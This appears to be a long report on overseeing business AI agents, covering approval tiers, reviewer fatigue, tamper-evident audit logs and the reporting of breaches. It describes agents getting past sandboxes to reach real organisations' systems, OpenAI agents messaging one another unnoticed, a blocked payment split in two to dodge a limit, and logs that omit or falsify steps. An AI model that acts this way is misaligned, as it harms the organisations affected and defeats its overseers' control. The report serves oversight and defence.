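| 1 | 60% | Password resets, access requests, questions about status | Proposes a solution and adjusts it until the employee who sent the ticket confirms it |
| 2 | 30% | Changes to the chart of accounts, failed connections between systems | Diagnoses the problem and proposes a fix, which an engineer must approve |
| 3 | 10% | Software releases, security changes, changes to permissions | Nothing; people do the work |

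The agent closes Tier 1 tickets without an engineer seeing them first. Every two weeks, a reviewer audits a cross-section of these tickets using the agent's record of how it classified each one and how confident it was. Dayos considers this safe because every Tier 1 action is reversible.

That is convincing for password resets but less so for access requests. The company can withdraw access it granted by mistake, but the employee may already have seen confidential information such as salaries. The employee's confirmation doesn't help either, because someone who gets access they shouldn't have is unlikely to report it. Dayos places "permission modifications" in Tier 3 but doesn't explain how they differ from access requests, although the boundary between the two is probably the most important in the scheme.

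Because the agent classifies the tickets, it also helps decide how closely people supervise it. If it mistakes a security change for a routine request, the ticket may never reach the engineer. The agent's login should therefore not have permission to change security settings, whatever tier the agent assigns.

### The reviewing load for 1,000 tickets

Suppose Dayos receives 1,000 tickets in these proportions and each approval takes an engineer five minutes. The five minutes is an assumption, not a figure from Dayos. If N is the number of tickets, p the share that needs approval and m the minutes per approval, the reviewing time in hours is

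H = N × p × m ÷ 60

For Tier 2, this gives 1,000 × 0.30 × 5 ÷ 60 = 25 hours. If an engineer also had to approve the Tier 1 tickets, all 900 approvals would take 75 hours, so tiering saves 50 hours.

The audits use up a little of the time saved. If the reviewer checks one Tier 1 ticket in ten, also for five minutes each, the 60 audits take five hours. The remaining 100 tickets, in Tier 3, take an engineer as long as they would without the agent.

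The total also depends heavily on the assumption that each review takes five minutes. Checking the diagnosis of a failed connection might easily take 15 minutes, which would raise the Tier 2 load to 75 hours, as much as approving all 900 tickets at five minutes each. If a manager budgets 25 hours and the work needs more, reviewers will probably rush.

The daily workload also depends on how quickly the tickets arrive. Engineers have 15 approvals a day if the 1,000 tickets arrive over four working weeks, but 60 a day, or five hours of reviewing, if they arrive in one week.

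A small audit can easily miss rare mistakes. If the agent handled six of the 600 Tier 1 tickets wrongly, a random sample of 60 would have only about a 47% chance of including any of them. The reviewer would do better to check every ticket that granted access to sensitive data and a smaller random sample of the rest.

Dayos says the change took 45 days and cut its annual licensing costs by $121,000. It doesn't report how often the agent made mistakes or how many of its proposals the engineers rejected, so the case is a useful example of a supervision design but gives little evidence of how well it works.

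### Enforcement before autonomy at MSD

MSD, a pharmaceutical company with 75,000 employees, classifies its agents by five levels of agency. The level depends on factors such as what actions an agent can take, its permissions, the data it uses and how closely people oversee it. Agents at the lower levels go through a light approval process, and those in the middle need an AI impact assessment. Those at higher levels need a review by the company's technology architects and, where appropriate, testing.

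MSD considers monitoring insufficient for the highest levels of autonomy. It requires software at its AI gateway to enforce the company's policies while an agent runs, and it won't enable higher levels of autonomy until this software is in place. MSD was still building the software when IMDA published the case in mid-2026, so the case can't show how well the enforcement works. Putting enforcement first is still sensible, because a company that grants autonomy first will be relying on people to catch mistakes when it no longer asks them to approve actions.

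MSD also restricts agents that come with software from other companies. Such an agent can work within its own vendor's product but by default can't act across MSD's other systems, where the vendor may not have tested it. The restriction also makes the agent easier to supervise, because its owner has to understand only one product.

IMDA recommends introducing agents gradually. This gives supervisors time to learn how an agent fails before it can do much damage. Singapore's Government Technology Agency (GovTech) took this approach with coding agents. In October 2025 it gave them only to its own staff, for use on lower-risk systems and without external tools. During that phase it built central logging and tested a way to connect agents to approved tools. It then began planning access for developers in other agencies and, later, contractors.

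### Automation bias and approval fatigue

Automation bias is the tendency to trust an automated system too much, especially one that has been reliable. Approval fatigue is the loss of attention that comes from answering one request after another. An engineer who sees only one request a day won't have approval fatigue but may still approve it without checking it properly because the agent has been right for months.

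Anthropic has published figures on both problems from its coding agent, Claude Code. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains why the company decided to have an AI classifier check most actions instead of asking the user. Users were approving 97% of permission requests. Most of those requests were probably harmless, so the approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless, but an experiment gives stronger evidence.

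Anthropic had a research company recruit 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were in an evaluation but not what it measured. During each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command did not run even if the tester approved it.

The testers rejected the dangerous command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers caught about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

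In this experiment, adding human review to the classifier would have caught few extra mistakes. The testers stopped only six commands that the classifier allowed, while the classifier stopped 800 that the testers approved. Together they would have caught 943, compared with 937 for the classifier alone, and 110 would have got past both.

These numbers may not apply to an engineer responsible for a company's live systems, who might read more carefully than testers who had nothing to lose from a wrong approval. The fall from 17% to 5% may be partly because people who rush are more likely to reach 50 requests. Anthropic ran the study to justify a change to its own product, and it doesn't report how many harmless commands the classifier blocked. Even so, the true detection rate could be well above the measured 13.6%, and approval by a busy user would still not look like a strong safeguard.

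Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and may have used each for different work.

Too many approval requests can also lead people to turn them off. According to Anthropic, 62% of users had at some point bypassed permission checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks bypassed. A company that requires approval for everything may therefore have less supervision than one that rarely requires it.

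Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans it showed them for whole tasks, compared with 3% of individual requests. Many of those rejections were probably about style or approach rather than danger, but the higher rate suggests that people pay more attention when a request gives them something they can judge.

An earlier Anthropic study, from February 2026, found that experienced users move away from approving each step. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let the agent run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, a share that rises with experience. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* adds that experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, although The Decoder describes the increase as small. In IOSCO's terms, these users have moved from "in the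 loop" to "on the loop". The study doesn't show whether they catch more mistakes that way.

Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves. This advice is compatible with its experiment if such changes are rare and the reviewer knows the system well. Dayos does something close to this, although an engineer with 60 approvals in a day would pass the 50 requests after which Anthropic's testers did worst. Dayos's engineers read a written diagnosis rather than a line of code, so they might tire more slowly or more quickly.

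### Making approval requests easier to judge

IMDA advises companies to keep approval requests short, make the risk clear and leave out long logs. For a complicated task, the reviewer should be able to edit the agent's plan instead of only accepting or rejecting it. For a high-risk action, the company can require the reviewer to write a reason before approving or rejecting it. This is meant to slow the reviewer down, but if the rule applies to every request, people will soon start pasting in the same reason.

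IMDA also suggests including extra information such as a confidence score, but this could make automation bias worse. Reid and colleagues note that language models often misstate their confidence, and a reviewer who sees "96% confident" may not check any further. Explanations could have the same effect. CodeBuddy describes complex commands in ordinary language, for example telling the user that a database backup won't change the original. This helps someone who can't read the command, but that person has to trust the description.

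A better request would include facts from a source other than the agent. For an £8,000 payment, the purchasing manager could see the purchase order, the invoice, the last price the company paid and whether the supplier's bank details have changed recently. Ordinary software can take all of these from the company's records, so the manager can notice a mismatch without trusting the agent's summary.

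Sending people fewer approval requests also helps. GovTech lets developers run some commands in a sandbox, an isolated part of the computer, without approving each one. The sandbox limits the damage a command can do, so developers can focus on actions that affect something outside it.

The reviewer must also know enough to disagree with the agent. IMDA gives the example of people who have an agent write software but lack the engineering knowledge to judge whether it is sound. It also warns that staff may lose basic skills as agents take over entry-level work. At Dayos, the agent now handles password resets and simple access requests, which new technicians would normally learn on. If trainees never do this work, the company may eventually struggle to find people who can review the harder tickets. IMDA recommends giving staff enough training and practical work to keep these skills.

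### Checking that reviewers really review

IMDA recommends tracking how often reviewers reject or modify an agent's actions (the override rate) and how long they take to respond. A low override rate or a very short response time may mean that reviewers approve everything automatically. IMDA gives no threshold for either measure, and it would be hard to choose one. It also suggests looking for reviewers whose decisions differ sharply from their colleagues'.

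The trouble with the override rate is that it depends on the agent as well as the reviewer. Suppose engineers receive the 300 approval requests from the Dayos example, and six of them are wrong:

| Reviewer | Wrong requests rejected | Sound requests rejected | Override rate | Share of wrong requests caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads everything carefully | 6 | 0 | 2% | 100% |
| Rejects a few almost at random | 1 | 5 | 2% | 17% |
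| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

The careful reviewer and the careless one have the same override rate. If the agent improves and makes only one mistake next month, the careful reviewer's rate will fall to 0.3% and look suspicious. An override rate of zero over several hundred requests is a good reason to investigate, but a rate of 2% doesn't show that the reviewer is reading the requests.

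Response times are more useful for finding bad reviews than for confirming good ones. Nobody can check a two-page diagnosis in four seconds, so an approval that fast is strong evidence that the engineer didn't read it. A response after six minutes could mean that the engineer read carefully or was away from the desk. Some staff will also wait before they click once they know that the company measures their response times.

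Rosenbacke and colleagues consider the number of decisions that changed after a challenge more informative than the number of times anyone stopped a system. Counting changed decisions is a better measure for plans and policies, where a reviewer and a colleague can argue about the merits. For routine payments it has the same weakness as the override rate, because a reviewer can change many decisions for poor reasons.

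A company can directly measure how often its managers catch bad requests by planting requests it knows to be wrong, as Anthropic did. The purchasing manager might occasionally see an invoice with altered bank details or a price ten times the usual one. The payment tool must block payment of these test invoices even if the manager approves them. The manager should know that such tests happen but not when.

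If a reviewer catches half of all planted requests on average, chance alone will vary their score between 6 and 14 out of 20 about 96% of the time. One month's tests are therefore enough to identify someone who misses nearly everything, but not to rank two fairly good reviewers. The tests should resemble real mistakes, because a reviewer who spots a crude fake may still miss a subtle error.

Planted requests show only how people handle the mistakes the company thought of. To find others, the company can ask a second engineer to re-examine some approved requests without the time pressure. This takes a lot of engineers' time, so it makes most sense for actions that would do serious harm if approved by mistake.

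If reviewers keep missing planted requests because they get 60 requests a day, telling them to concentrate is unlikely to help much. The company can share the work among more people, narrow the agent's authority so that it asks less often, or replace some approvals with fixed checks. For the purchasing agent, one such check would hold any payment to a supplier whose bank details had changed in the past month until someone had called the supplier on a number the company already had. The hold would apply even if the purchasing manager had approved the payment.

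## How agents' actions are recorded and audited

Suppose an auditor asks about an £8,000 payment that the purchasing agent made two months ago. The purchasing manager approves dozens of requests a month and can't remember this one, and the IT department has since changed the agent's model. The auditor has to rely on the accountability record, which shows what the agent did, under what authority, and who approved the action or could have stopped it.

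### What the record must contain

An outsider should be able to reconstruct the payment without relying on anyone's memory. That takes information from several systems:

| Item | Entry for the £8,000 payment | Best source |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Purchasing agent 01, with the versions of its model, instructions and tools at the time | Agent register |
| Principal | Example Components Ltd | Login service |
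| Authority relied on | The company's grant to the purchasing manager and the manager's grant to the agent | Login service |
| Inputs | The purchase order and invoice the agent read | Document store |
| Tool call | Payment tool, with the supplier, account number and amount | Gateway |
| Policy check | The version of the payment rules and the outcome: approval needed and found | Gateway |
| Approval | The purchasing manager, at 14:02, for this supplier, account and amount | Approval service |
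| Result | Payment accepted at 14:03, with the bank's reference | Bank |

A shared transaction number has to link these entries. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026) describes a lender whose agents check the identities of people applying for consumer credit. The lender logged the agents' tool calls, but an internal audit couldn't connect them to decisions about particular applicants. The lender solved this by attaching a case number to every call, which meant changing the interface of every tool.

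An agent's audit log can easily omit details of a payment, such as the amount and account number. The IETF's *AI-Auth* (2026), an Internet-Draft that one of its working groups has since adopted, lists the minimum contents of such a log, including the agent, the tool, the action requested and the decision. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, points out that the list doesn't require details such as the recipient. A log could therefore meet the minimum and show that the payment tool ran with permission, but not whether it sent £500 or £50,000.

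One field missing from a log can make a rule impossible to check. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Auditable Agents* for rules that software can check from recorded fields. For example, a log that omits amounts can't show whether an agent kept to a £5,000 limit, however many entries it contains.

The record should also include failed attempts. If the gateway blocks a £7,200 payment and the agent then sends two payments of £3,600, a log of completed payments would show only two ordinary transactions. Nian and colleagues found that existing tools rarely record retries, approvals and handovers between agents as separate stages.

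If a sub-agent places an order, the record needs to include every grant of authority in the chain of delegation. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) argues that a record naming only the agent that acted can't show whose authority it acted under.

### Why the agent shouldn't write its own record

Most agents' logs come from the harness. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined 16 frameworks for building agents and found that none kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. An AI model judged each framework from its source code, and a model from another company agreed on 15 of the 16.

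A log can be misleading even when nobody intends to deceive. SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, accepts one tool call at a time. When its model sent three calls together, the harness rejected the message and prompted the model to send a single call, but it recorded neither the message nor the rejection. With one company's model, the harness left rejected calls out of the log in 19 of 28 runs, and nothing in those logs looked wrong.

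Careful reading doesn't reliably reveal whether a log has been altered. Dai and colleagues took 115 logs and removed, changed or added one item in a copy of each. One AI reader flagged 49% of the altered copies and 5% of the originals as altered. Another flagged 85% of the altered copies, but also 42% of the originals. Three people also read each log, and a majority flagged 37% of the altered copies and 10% of the originals.

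A second record, kept outside the harness, worked much better. A separate program logged every message between the harness and the model, every process the harness started and every file it changed. Software then compared this record with the harness's log, treating anything missing from the log as an omission and anything found only in the log as an invention or a change. With the comparison rules fixed in advance, this method found 64 of 66 alterations. It raised no false alarms about invented or changed entries in 84 unaltered logs.

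These tests covered short coding tasks, so the exact figures may not apply to payments. But the method resembles the way accountants check a company's books against its bank statement.

The outside record has to cover actions as well as messages. In another test, Dai and colleagues made the harness change a failed software test into a pass before the model saw the result. The record of messages then contained the same false result as the log. The record of processes showed the real result, which exposed the change in all 11 runs where the test had failed.

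A company can have its enforcement point write the second record, since every call already passes through it. Nian and colleagues report that one such gateway, Aegis, checked each call and wrote a signed record with a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds. Users would hardly notice this delay, since a language model typically takes at least a second to respond. Aegis was better at recording which agent made a call than who had delegated the work to that agent.

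### How tamper-evident logs work

A tamper-evident log doesn't prevent changes, but it makes them detectable. It relies on hashes, which are short fingerprints that a standard formula calculates from a piece of text. Changing one digit of the text produces a completely different hash. In a hash-chained log, the hash of each entry also covers the hash before it:

hᵢ = H(entryᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

If somebody changes the amount in entry 50 from £7,200 to £4,900, the entry no longer matches its stored hash. Recalculating that hash breaks the link to entry 51, repairing that link breaks the one to entry 52, and so on to the end of the log.

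Someone who controls the whole log could still recalculate every hash from entry 50 onwards and produce a new chain with no visible fault. The company can guard against this by sending the latest hash to its auditor every night. A rewritten chain won't match the hashes the auditor already holds.

Nian and colleagues grade the protection of logs on four levels:

- **Level 0:** anyone with access can change an entry without detection.
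- **Level 1:** the system only adds entries, and nobody can delete or reorder them.
- **Level 2:** a hash chain links the entries.
- **Level 3:** a digital signature lets outsiders verify the entries without relying on the system that produced them.

Even the highest level doesn't show that the entries were true when the system wrote them. Dai and colleagues added a hash chain to a harness, then made the harness leave a message out of the log in 14 runs and add a fabricated one in another 14. The chain passed its check in all 28 runs. Numbering the entries reveals when one is later removed, but not when an action was never logged.

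An individual submission to the IETF argues that independent parties should therefore hold the evidence about agents, in a form that makes omissions detectable and that outsiders can verify without the operator's cooperation. For the purchasing agent, the bank's record of payments already comes close to this.

### Why a model's stated reasoning is weak evidence

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act, and companies can keep this text. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises developers to log it, including plans the agent considered and rejected. The log can help an auditor decide where to look, but it may not reflect what led to the action.

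Researchers can test whether a model's explanation of its reasoning is faithful by adding a hint to a question. If the hint changes the model's answer, a faithful explanation should mention it. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues in which reasoning models disclosed their use of a hint in only 1–20% of cases. It also cites a study by Young of 12 openly available models, whose faithfulness scores ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. According to research reviewed in *Lie to Me* (2026), explanations can also seem faithful while leaving out important factors.

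Newer models may do better on faithfulness tests, but deployers have little evidence to judge by. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) finds that no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of these tests. Anthropic and OpenAI report some results but use different methods.

Suppose the purchasing agent wrote that it chose a supplier for its low price. The auditor can confirm from the quotes that this supplier was the cheapest, but not that price was the reason, because a hidden instruction in the supplier's catalogue could have led the agent to the same choice. The auditor should base findings on what the agent read, which calls it made and what happened, and use the agent's explanation only as a lead.

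### Privacy and retention

Surapani and colleagues warn that a complete log can contain personal data, the model's reasoning and details of access tokens, which makes it a valuable target. For example, if an office assistant's log includes every salary the assistant looked up, anyone who can open the log can see those salaries.

The company can avoid storing much of this. The IETF draft recommends logging an identifier or hash of a token instead of the token itself. The lender that Guda and colleagues describe removes personal details or replaces them with codes before the model receives any data, and keeps the key to the codes in its own systems.

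For the purchasing agent, the company could keep invoices in its document store and put only their hashes in the log. It could then delete an old invoice without breaking the hash chain, but after that nobody could reconstruct what the agent had read.

Different people need different parts of the record. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) proposes separate views for four groups. Users would see the important steps, developers the detailed errors, and auditors the policy versions, credentials and overrides. Someone affected by an action would see only that action, the reason given for it, who is responsible and how to seek a remedy.

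The EU's AI Act requires records from some systems to be kept for at least six months. That is too short for a company that audits its agents once a year, because the evidence of a breach in January could be gone by December. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026), which reports on a workshop of 30 experts, suggests different retention rules for routine data and for evidence that regulators need. For example, the company could delete its agents' full conversations after a year but keep the amounts, approvals and policy checks for as long as it keeps its accounts.

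Storage is probably a minor cost. In one set of tests by Dai and colleagues, the second record took up 1.08 times as much space as the logs it was used to check, although their own storage method took up 2.78 times as much. A company is likely to spend more on protecting and reviewing the records.

### Comparing the three lists

An auditor can compare three lists of operations for the same period: those disclosed as authorised in the agent register, those the system settings allow the agent to perform, and those it performed according to the accountability records.

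Suppose the purchasing agent's register entry lists 12 operations, and its systems allow all of them. In total, however, the systems allow 19. The agent used nine operations in September, of which eight were on the disclosed list. The auditor would report three findings:

| Finding | Calculation | Number | What the company should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excess permissions (available but not disclosed) | 19 − 12 | 7 | Remove the access, or have someone entitled to do so approve and disclose it |
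| Unused permissions (disclosed but not used) | 12 − 8 | 4 | Ask whether the agent still needs them |
| Breach (used but not disclosed) | 9 − 8 | 1 | Suspend the access, preserve the evidence and investigate |

The agent committed the breach by using one of its seven excess permissions. The other six, which might include issuing refunds or reading payroll, still deserve attention even though the agent hasn't used them. At the lender described by Guda and colleagues, access reviews found service accounts with permissions that no role justified. These were control failures even though nobody had misused the permissions.

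The company has to decide whether the agent should have permission for each of the seven operations before adding them to the register. Adding them all would make the lists match without making the agent safer.

The company should ask the agent's owner about an unused permission before removing it. The agent may need to cancel an order only once a year, and may not have needed to in September. If the owner can't say when the agent would use the permission, the company should remove it.

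If the breach was that the agent changed a supplier's bank details, the company should block that operation at once and hold payments to the supplier. The auditor's figure counts kinds of operation, so "one breach" could mean that the agent changed the details once or 200 times. The company also has to find out whether someone authorised the change without updating the register. If someone did, the agent broke its disclosed limits but may have acted within its actual authority.

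A list of operations can also be too coarse. "Pay a supplier" appears on all three lists, but an unapproved payment of £7,200 is still a breach. The auditor therefore also has to check the amounts, payees and approvals within each permitted operation.

### What the records can settle

The comparison depends on knowing exactly what the company claims. According to Zhao, an auditable claim must specify four things before anyone examines the evidence:

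1. The policy and its version
2. The actions and period the claim covers
3. The records needed to check it, and who writes them
4. The rule for deciding whether the evidence supports it

The claim "Our agent is safe" does not specify which actions, period or policy it covers, which records an auditor should check, or the rule for deciding whether it is true. "Every payment above £5,000 in September had the purchasing manager's prior approval under version 3 of the payment policy" is much more specific, but the company would still have to name the records and the decision rule.

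Zhao allows an auditor to judge a claim about every action as supported, contradicted or undecidable. In an example invented for teaching, a firm whose agent emails documents says that a person approves every external email. The auditor makes this claim checkable by narrowing it to external emails sent in March with attachments. For each one, the firm's authorisation server must hold a prior approval naming the recipient and the file.

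Three of these emails show how the verdicts work:

- For one email, the agent's log, the authorisation server and the mail gateway all agree. This email followed the policy.
- Another has only a confirmation in the agent's chat window, and a complete server log contains no approval. This email broke the policy, so the claim about March is false.
- For a third, the firm lost the server's log while moving its storage. Nobody can tell whether this email followed the policy, and the lost log is a separate failing.

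A confirmation in the chat window isn't enough to show that a person authorised an action, because the agent's own software generates it. Under the IETF draft, such a confirmation counts as authorisation only if it is tied to a grant from the authorisation server. Even a proper grant doesn't show that the person understood what they were approving.

One properly documented breach disproves a claim that an agent always followed its rules. Supporting the claim is harder, because the auditor needs evidence that no action is missing from the records. Zhao proves that an agent's own log can't provide this evidence, however securely it is signed, if the agent could have left out a breach without changing any independent record.

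### What a clean sample shows

If the agent performs 100,000 actions, an auditor may have time to examine only 300. Suppose the auditor chooses them at random and finds no breach. If p is the true share of breaches, the chance of a clean sample of n actions is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean sample would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.01

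The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that no more than about 1% of the actions were breaches, which could still mean about 1,000 breaches in 100,000 actions. A sample of 3,000 with no breaches would lower the bound to about 0.1%, or 100 breaches.

These figures assume that the log is complete and the auditor recognises every breach. If the agent took another 5,000 actions that were not logged, the sample provides no information about them. If the auditor notices only half of the breaches, the upper bound from a clean sample of 300 doubles to about 2%.

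Serious breaches can occur in far fewer than 1% of transcripts. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts of its own evaluations and found three incidents, later four, in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. If each incident took up one transcript, a random sample of 300 transcripts would have had less than a 1% chance of including any.

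Software can compare every payment with the £5,000 limit, so the company doesn't need to use sampling for that check. Sampling is more useful for questions that need judgement, such as whether the goods were for the workshop. If the auditor also reviews every first payment to a new account, the random sample comes from the remaining payments, and the calculation above applies only to those.

### Reviewing documents, inspecting settings and testing the agent

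Reviewing past actions can't show whether a control would stop a payment the agent has never tried to make. Auditors can combine it with three other methods:

| Method | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Document review | What the company says the agent may do, and who approved it | Settings that don't match the documents |
| Configuration inspection | What the systems would allow on the day of the inspection | Past actions, earlier settings and faults in how the controls run |
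| Live testing | Whether a control stops a particular attempt | Any route or situation that nobody tests |

Document review is the cheapest form of audit, and it finds problems such as a missing owner or an expired authority, but it can't reveal that an agent's bank credential has no spending cap. An auditor who knows about the credential would find that in minutes by inspecting its settings.

Software can help with inspection, but its findings need checking. Zhao reports results from a benchmark for finding agents with more access than they need, which contains 1,187 agent configurations from six sources. On four of the sources, a set of rules based on guidance from the security organisation OWASP did better than flagging every configuration, but on the other two it did slightly worse. An average score would not show this difference, so a company should test such a tool on its own agents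 before relying on it.

In a live test, the auditor could ask the purchasing agent to pay £5,001 to a test account without approval, then send the same request directly to the payment tool. If the agent refuses but the tool accepts, the company is relying on the model to enforce the limit. The auditor should also try two payments of £3,000 for the same purchase. A few harmless requests are worth including too, because a system that blocks everything would pass every test for breaches.

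Nian and colleagues report that Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in one set of tests and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. The researchers selected the attacks, so this isn't evidence that Aegis would block every attack.

### What ISO/IEC 42001 certification establishes

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. It covers matters such as policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and internal reviews. An outside certification body audits the organisation and issues a certificate for a stated scope, which may be all or part of the organisation.

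If Example Components had this certificate, a supplier would have some evidence that the company assigns responsibility for its AI systems, assesses their risks and follows up on problems. The certificate wouldn't show that the purchasing agent stays within its £5,000 limit or that its log is complete. The standard has a control on event logging but doesn't prescribe what a log entry looks like. The supplier should check the certificate's scope, since it may not cover the purchasing department.

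Certificates usually last three years, with a yearly audit to check that the system still works. A new model in the purchasing agent doesn't invalidate the certificate, because a certified company should have a process for handling such changes. A test report on the agent itself, however, describes a particular combination of model, instructions, tools and permissions, and becomes less reliable when any of them changes.

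The company can limit this problem by stating the exact versions in the report. Readers can then compare them with those in the accountability records. The comparison would also reveal a provider's update that the company had missed, as long as the provider gives the new model a new version number.

### Continuous and graded assurance

Continuous assurance means checking an agent throughout its use, so that approval depends on current evidence. In Zabolotnii's proposal, a person's approval of an action covers only the versions of the component, rules, context, input and output they reviewed. If any of these changes before the agent acts, the approval lapses. A missing record counts as a failure in the running system, rather than as paperwork to fix later.

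If a supplier changed its bank details after the manager approved an £8,000 payment by the purchasing agent, the payment tool would reject the old approval and require a new one. Zabolotnii has tested the proposal only on artificial cases, so it isn't clear how often approvals would lapse in a working company. Frequent lapses could add to approval fatigue.

A company could apply the same idea to audits of the whole agent. It would repeat the live tests when the agent gets a new model, and compare the three lists again when the agent gets a new tool. Correcting a telephone number in the register would require neither. Jenkins and colleagues leave open several questions about such schemes, including who watches for changes after deployment, what evidence justifies recertification and who may suspend an approval.

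Some agents need more checking than others. An agent that only requests quotes may need no more than a review by its owner. One that makes payments should have its settings inspected, its controls tested and its log compared with the bank's records. An outside auditor would be worth the cost where a breach could seriously harm people who have no say in how the company runs the agent.

Graded assurance levels could help buyers understand how an agent's actions are recorded, but only if it is clear what the levels measure. The four levels from Nian and colleagues, for example, grade how well a log resists alteration, so a signed log that leaves out half of an agent's payments would still reach the top level.

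*When Agents Act Unwatched* recommends that nobody describe an agent's work as "verified" without saying who checked it, what evidence they used, how independent they were and when they stopped checking. Example Components could write: "Our internal auditors compared all September payments with the bank's records and tested the £5,000 limit on 1 October. No outside auditor has tested the agent." A supplier would find this more useful than a statement that the agent has "Level 3 assurance".

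### Auditors' access and independence

An auditor who sees only the files a company chooses to send can't tell what is missing. For the purchasing agent, the auditor needs read access to the register, the credential settings, the gateway's rules and the history of changes to each. Payment records should come straight from the bank. To run live tests, the auditor also needs permission and a safe account to receive any payment that gets through.

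If a provider runs the agent, the company's contract should secure these rights, because the provider may hold the only copy of some logs. Zhao advises buyers to ask who writes each record and whether their auditor can obtain it. A provider's copy can also be evidence against a dishonest operator. In one set of tests, Dai and colleagues retrieved a model provider's copies of all 708 calls, and each exactly matched their outside record.

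When several companies' agents work together, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* makes the operator of the coordinating software responsible for keeping the records consistent. This is practical, but the other companies should keep their own records in case the operator is at fault.

Rosenbacke and colleagues want outside checkers whom the organisation neither pays nor controls, even if they work in its building. Most commercial auditors would not qualify, since their clients pay them. A company can still reduce the conflict of interest by having its board, rather than the finance director who sponsors the agent, appoint the auditor. The auditor also shouldn't have helped to build or configure the agent.

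Independence also matters less if the auditor's findings have no effect. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that a record alone provides "answerability, not accountability", because accountability requires that the record can lead to a correction or a penalty. They note that outsiders who check AI laboratories can usually ask questions, warn or publish, but can't stop anything. Example Components could give its auditor more influence by agreeing in advance that a confirmed breach suspends the agent's bank credential until the auditor has tested the repair and the board has accepted the result.

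## How breaches of an agent's limits are reported

Suspending the agent is only part of the response to a breach. If the purchasing agent has changed a supplier's bank details, the company also has to warn the supplier, tell a regulator if the law requires it, work out what else the agent did, and fix the limits or controls that failed. Some of these steps can't wait for the others. A supplier warned on the first day, before anyone knows why the agent broke the rules, can start checking for missing payments.

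Three breaches in 2026 show how reporting works in practice. All three involved agents that AI companies were running internally with reduced safeguards, so these agents aren't typical of the ones businesses buy. But the public accounts of what the companies knew and when are unusually detailed.

### Three breaches in 2026

In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test gained unauthorised access to the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the test environment was supposed to keep the agents off the internet and separate from one another.

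Anthropic then searched its own cybersecurity tests and found that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the prompt described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Apart from this false description, the prompt set no limits on which systems the models could target.

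The third case began in June, when an OpenAI agent researching medical spending opened non-public files on a portal where the public could request statistics from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI said that its models "took actions we did not intend", according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

| | Hugging Face | Anthropic's tests | Medicare portal |
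|---|---|---|---|
| Limit | No internet access; agents kept separate | Prompt said there was no internet access; no list of permitted targets | Research task; public access to statistics only |
| Date of breach | From 11 July | From April | 18 June |
| Who discovered it | Hugging Face, and later OpenAI | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| When the developer identified it | 20 July | 24 July | By 12 August |
| When the developer told those affected | By 21 July | 27 July, for the two it could reach | 10 September |
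| From identification to notice | About 1 day | 3 days | 29 days |
| From breach to notice | About 10 days | 3 to 4 months for the earliest | 84 days |

The Anthropic column covers only the three incidents it disclosed in July. It later found a fourth, from January.

### Finding the breach and stopping the agent

Hugging Face detected the intrusion on its own systems and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged in its first public notice that Hugging Face had already begun containing the damage when OpenAI contacted it. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alert only on 19 July, and its staff connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day.

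Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several earlier warnings. In late May, more than seven weeks before the alert, an internal team saw agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet. On 5 July, after the agents' activity caused an outage, the security team opened an incident and began repairs. The leaders responsible for that response didn't know about the messages or understand what they meant, so the tests resumed, and the agents were back online by 8 July.

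OpenAI also had software that monitors models' written reasoning, but it wasn't running on these tests. The company says the current version would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may be a generous estimate, because OpenAI has since used the incident to improve its monitoring.

Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July, the day it first found suspicious transcripts. It was right to do this before it had identified all three incidents, which took another day. Pausing a test only delays a developer's work, but a deployer whose agent does urgent work needs to decide in advance who will take over if the agent is paused. Anthropic's pause could only prevent new breaches, since the earliest ones had happened months before.

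Affected organisations can't be relied on to find a breach themselves. Neither of the two organisations Anthropic first reached had noticed anything, and the Australian government hadn't detected the Medicare breach. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary inquiry that the breach "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

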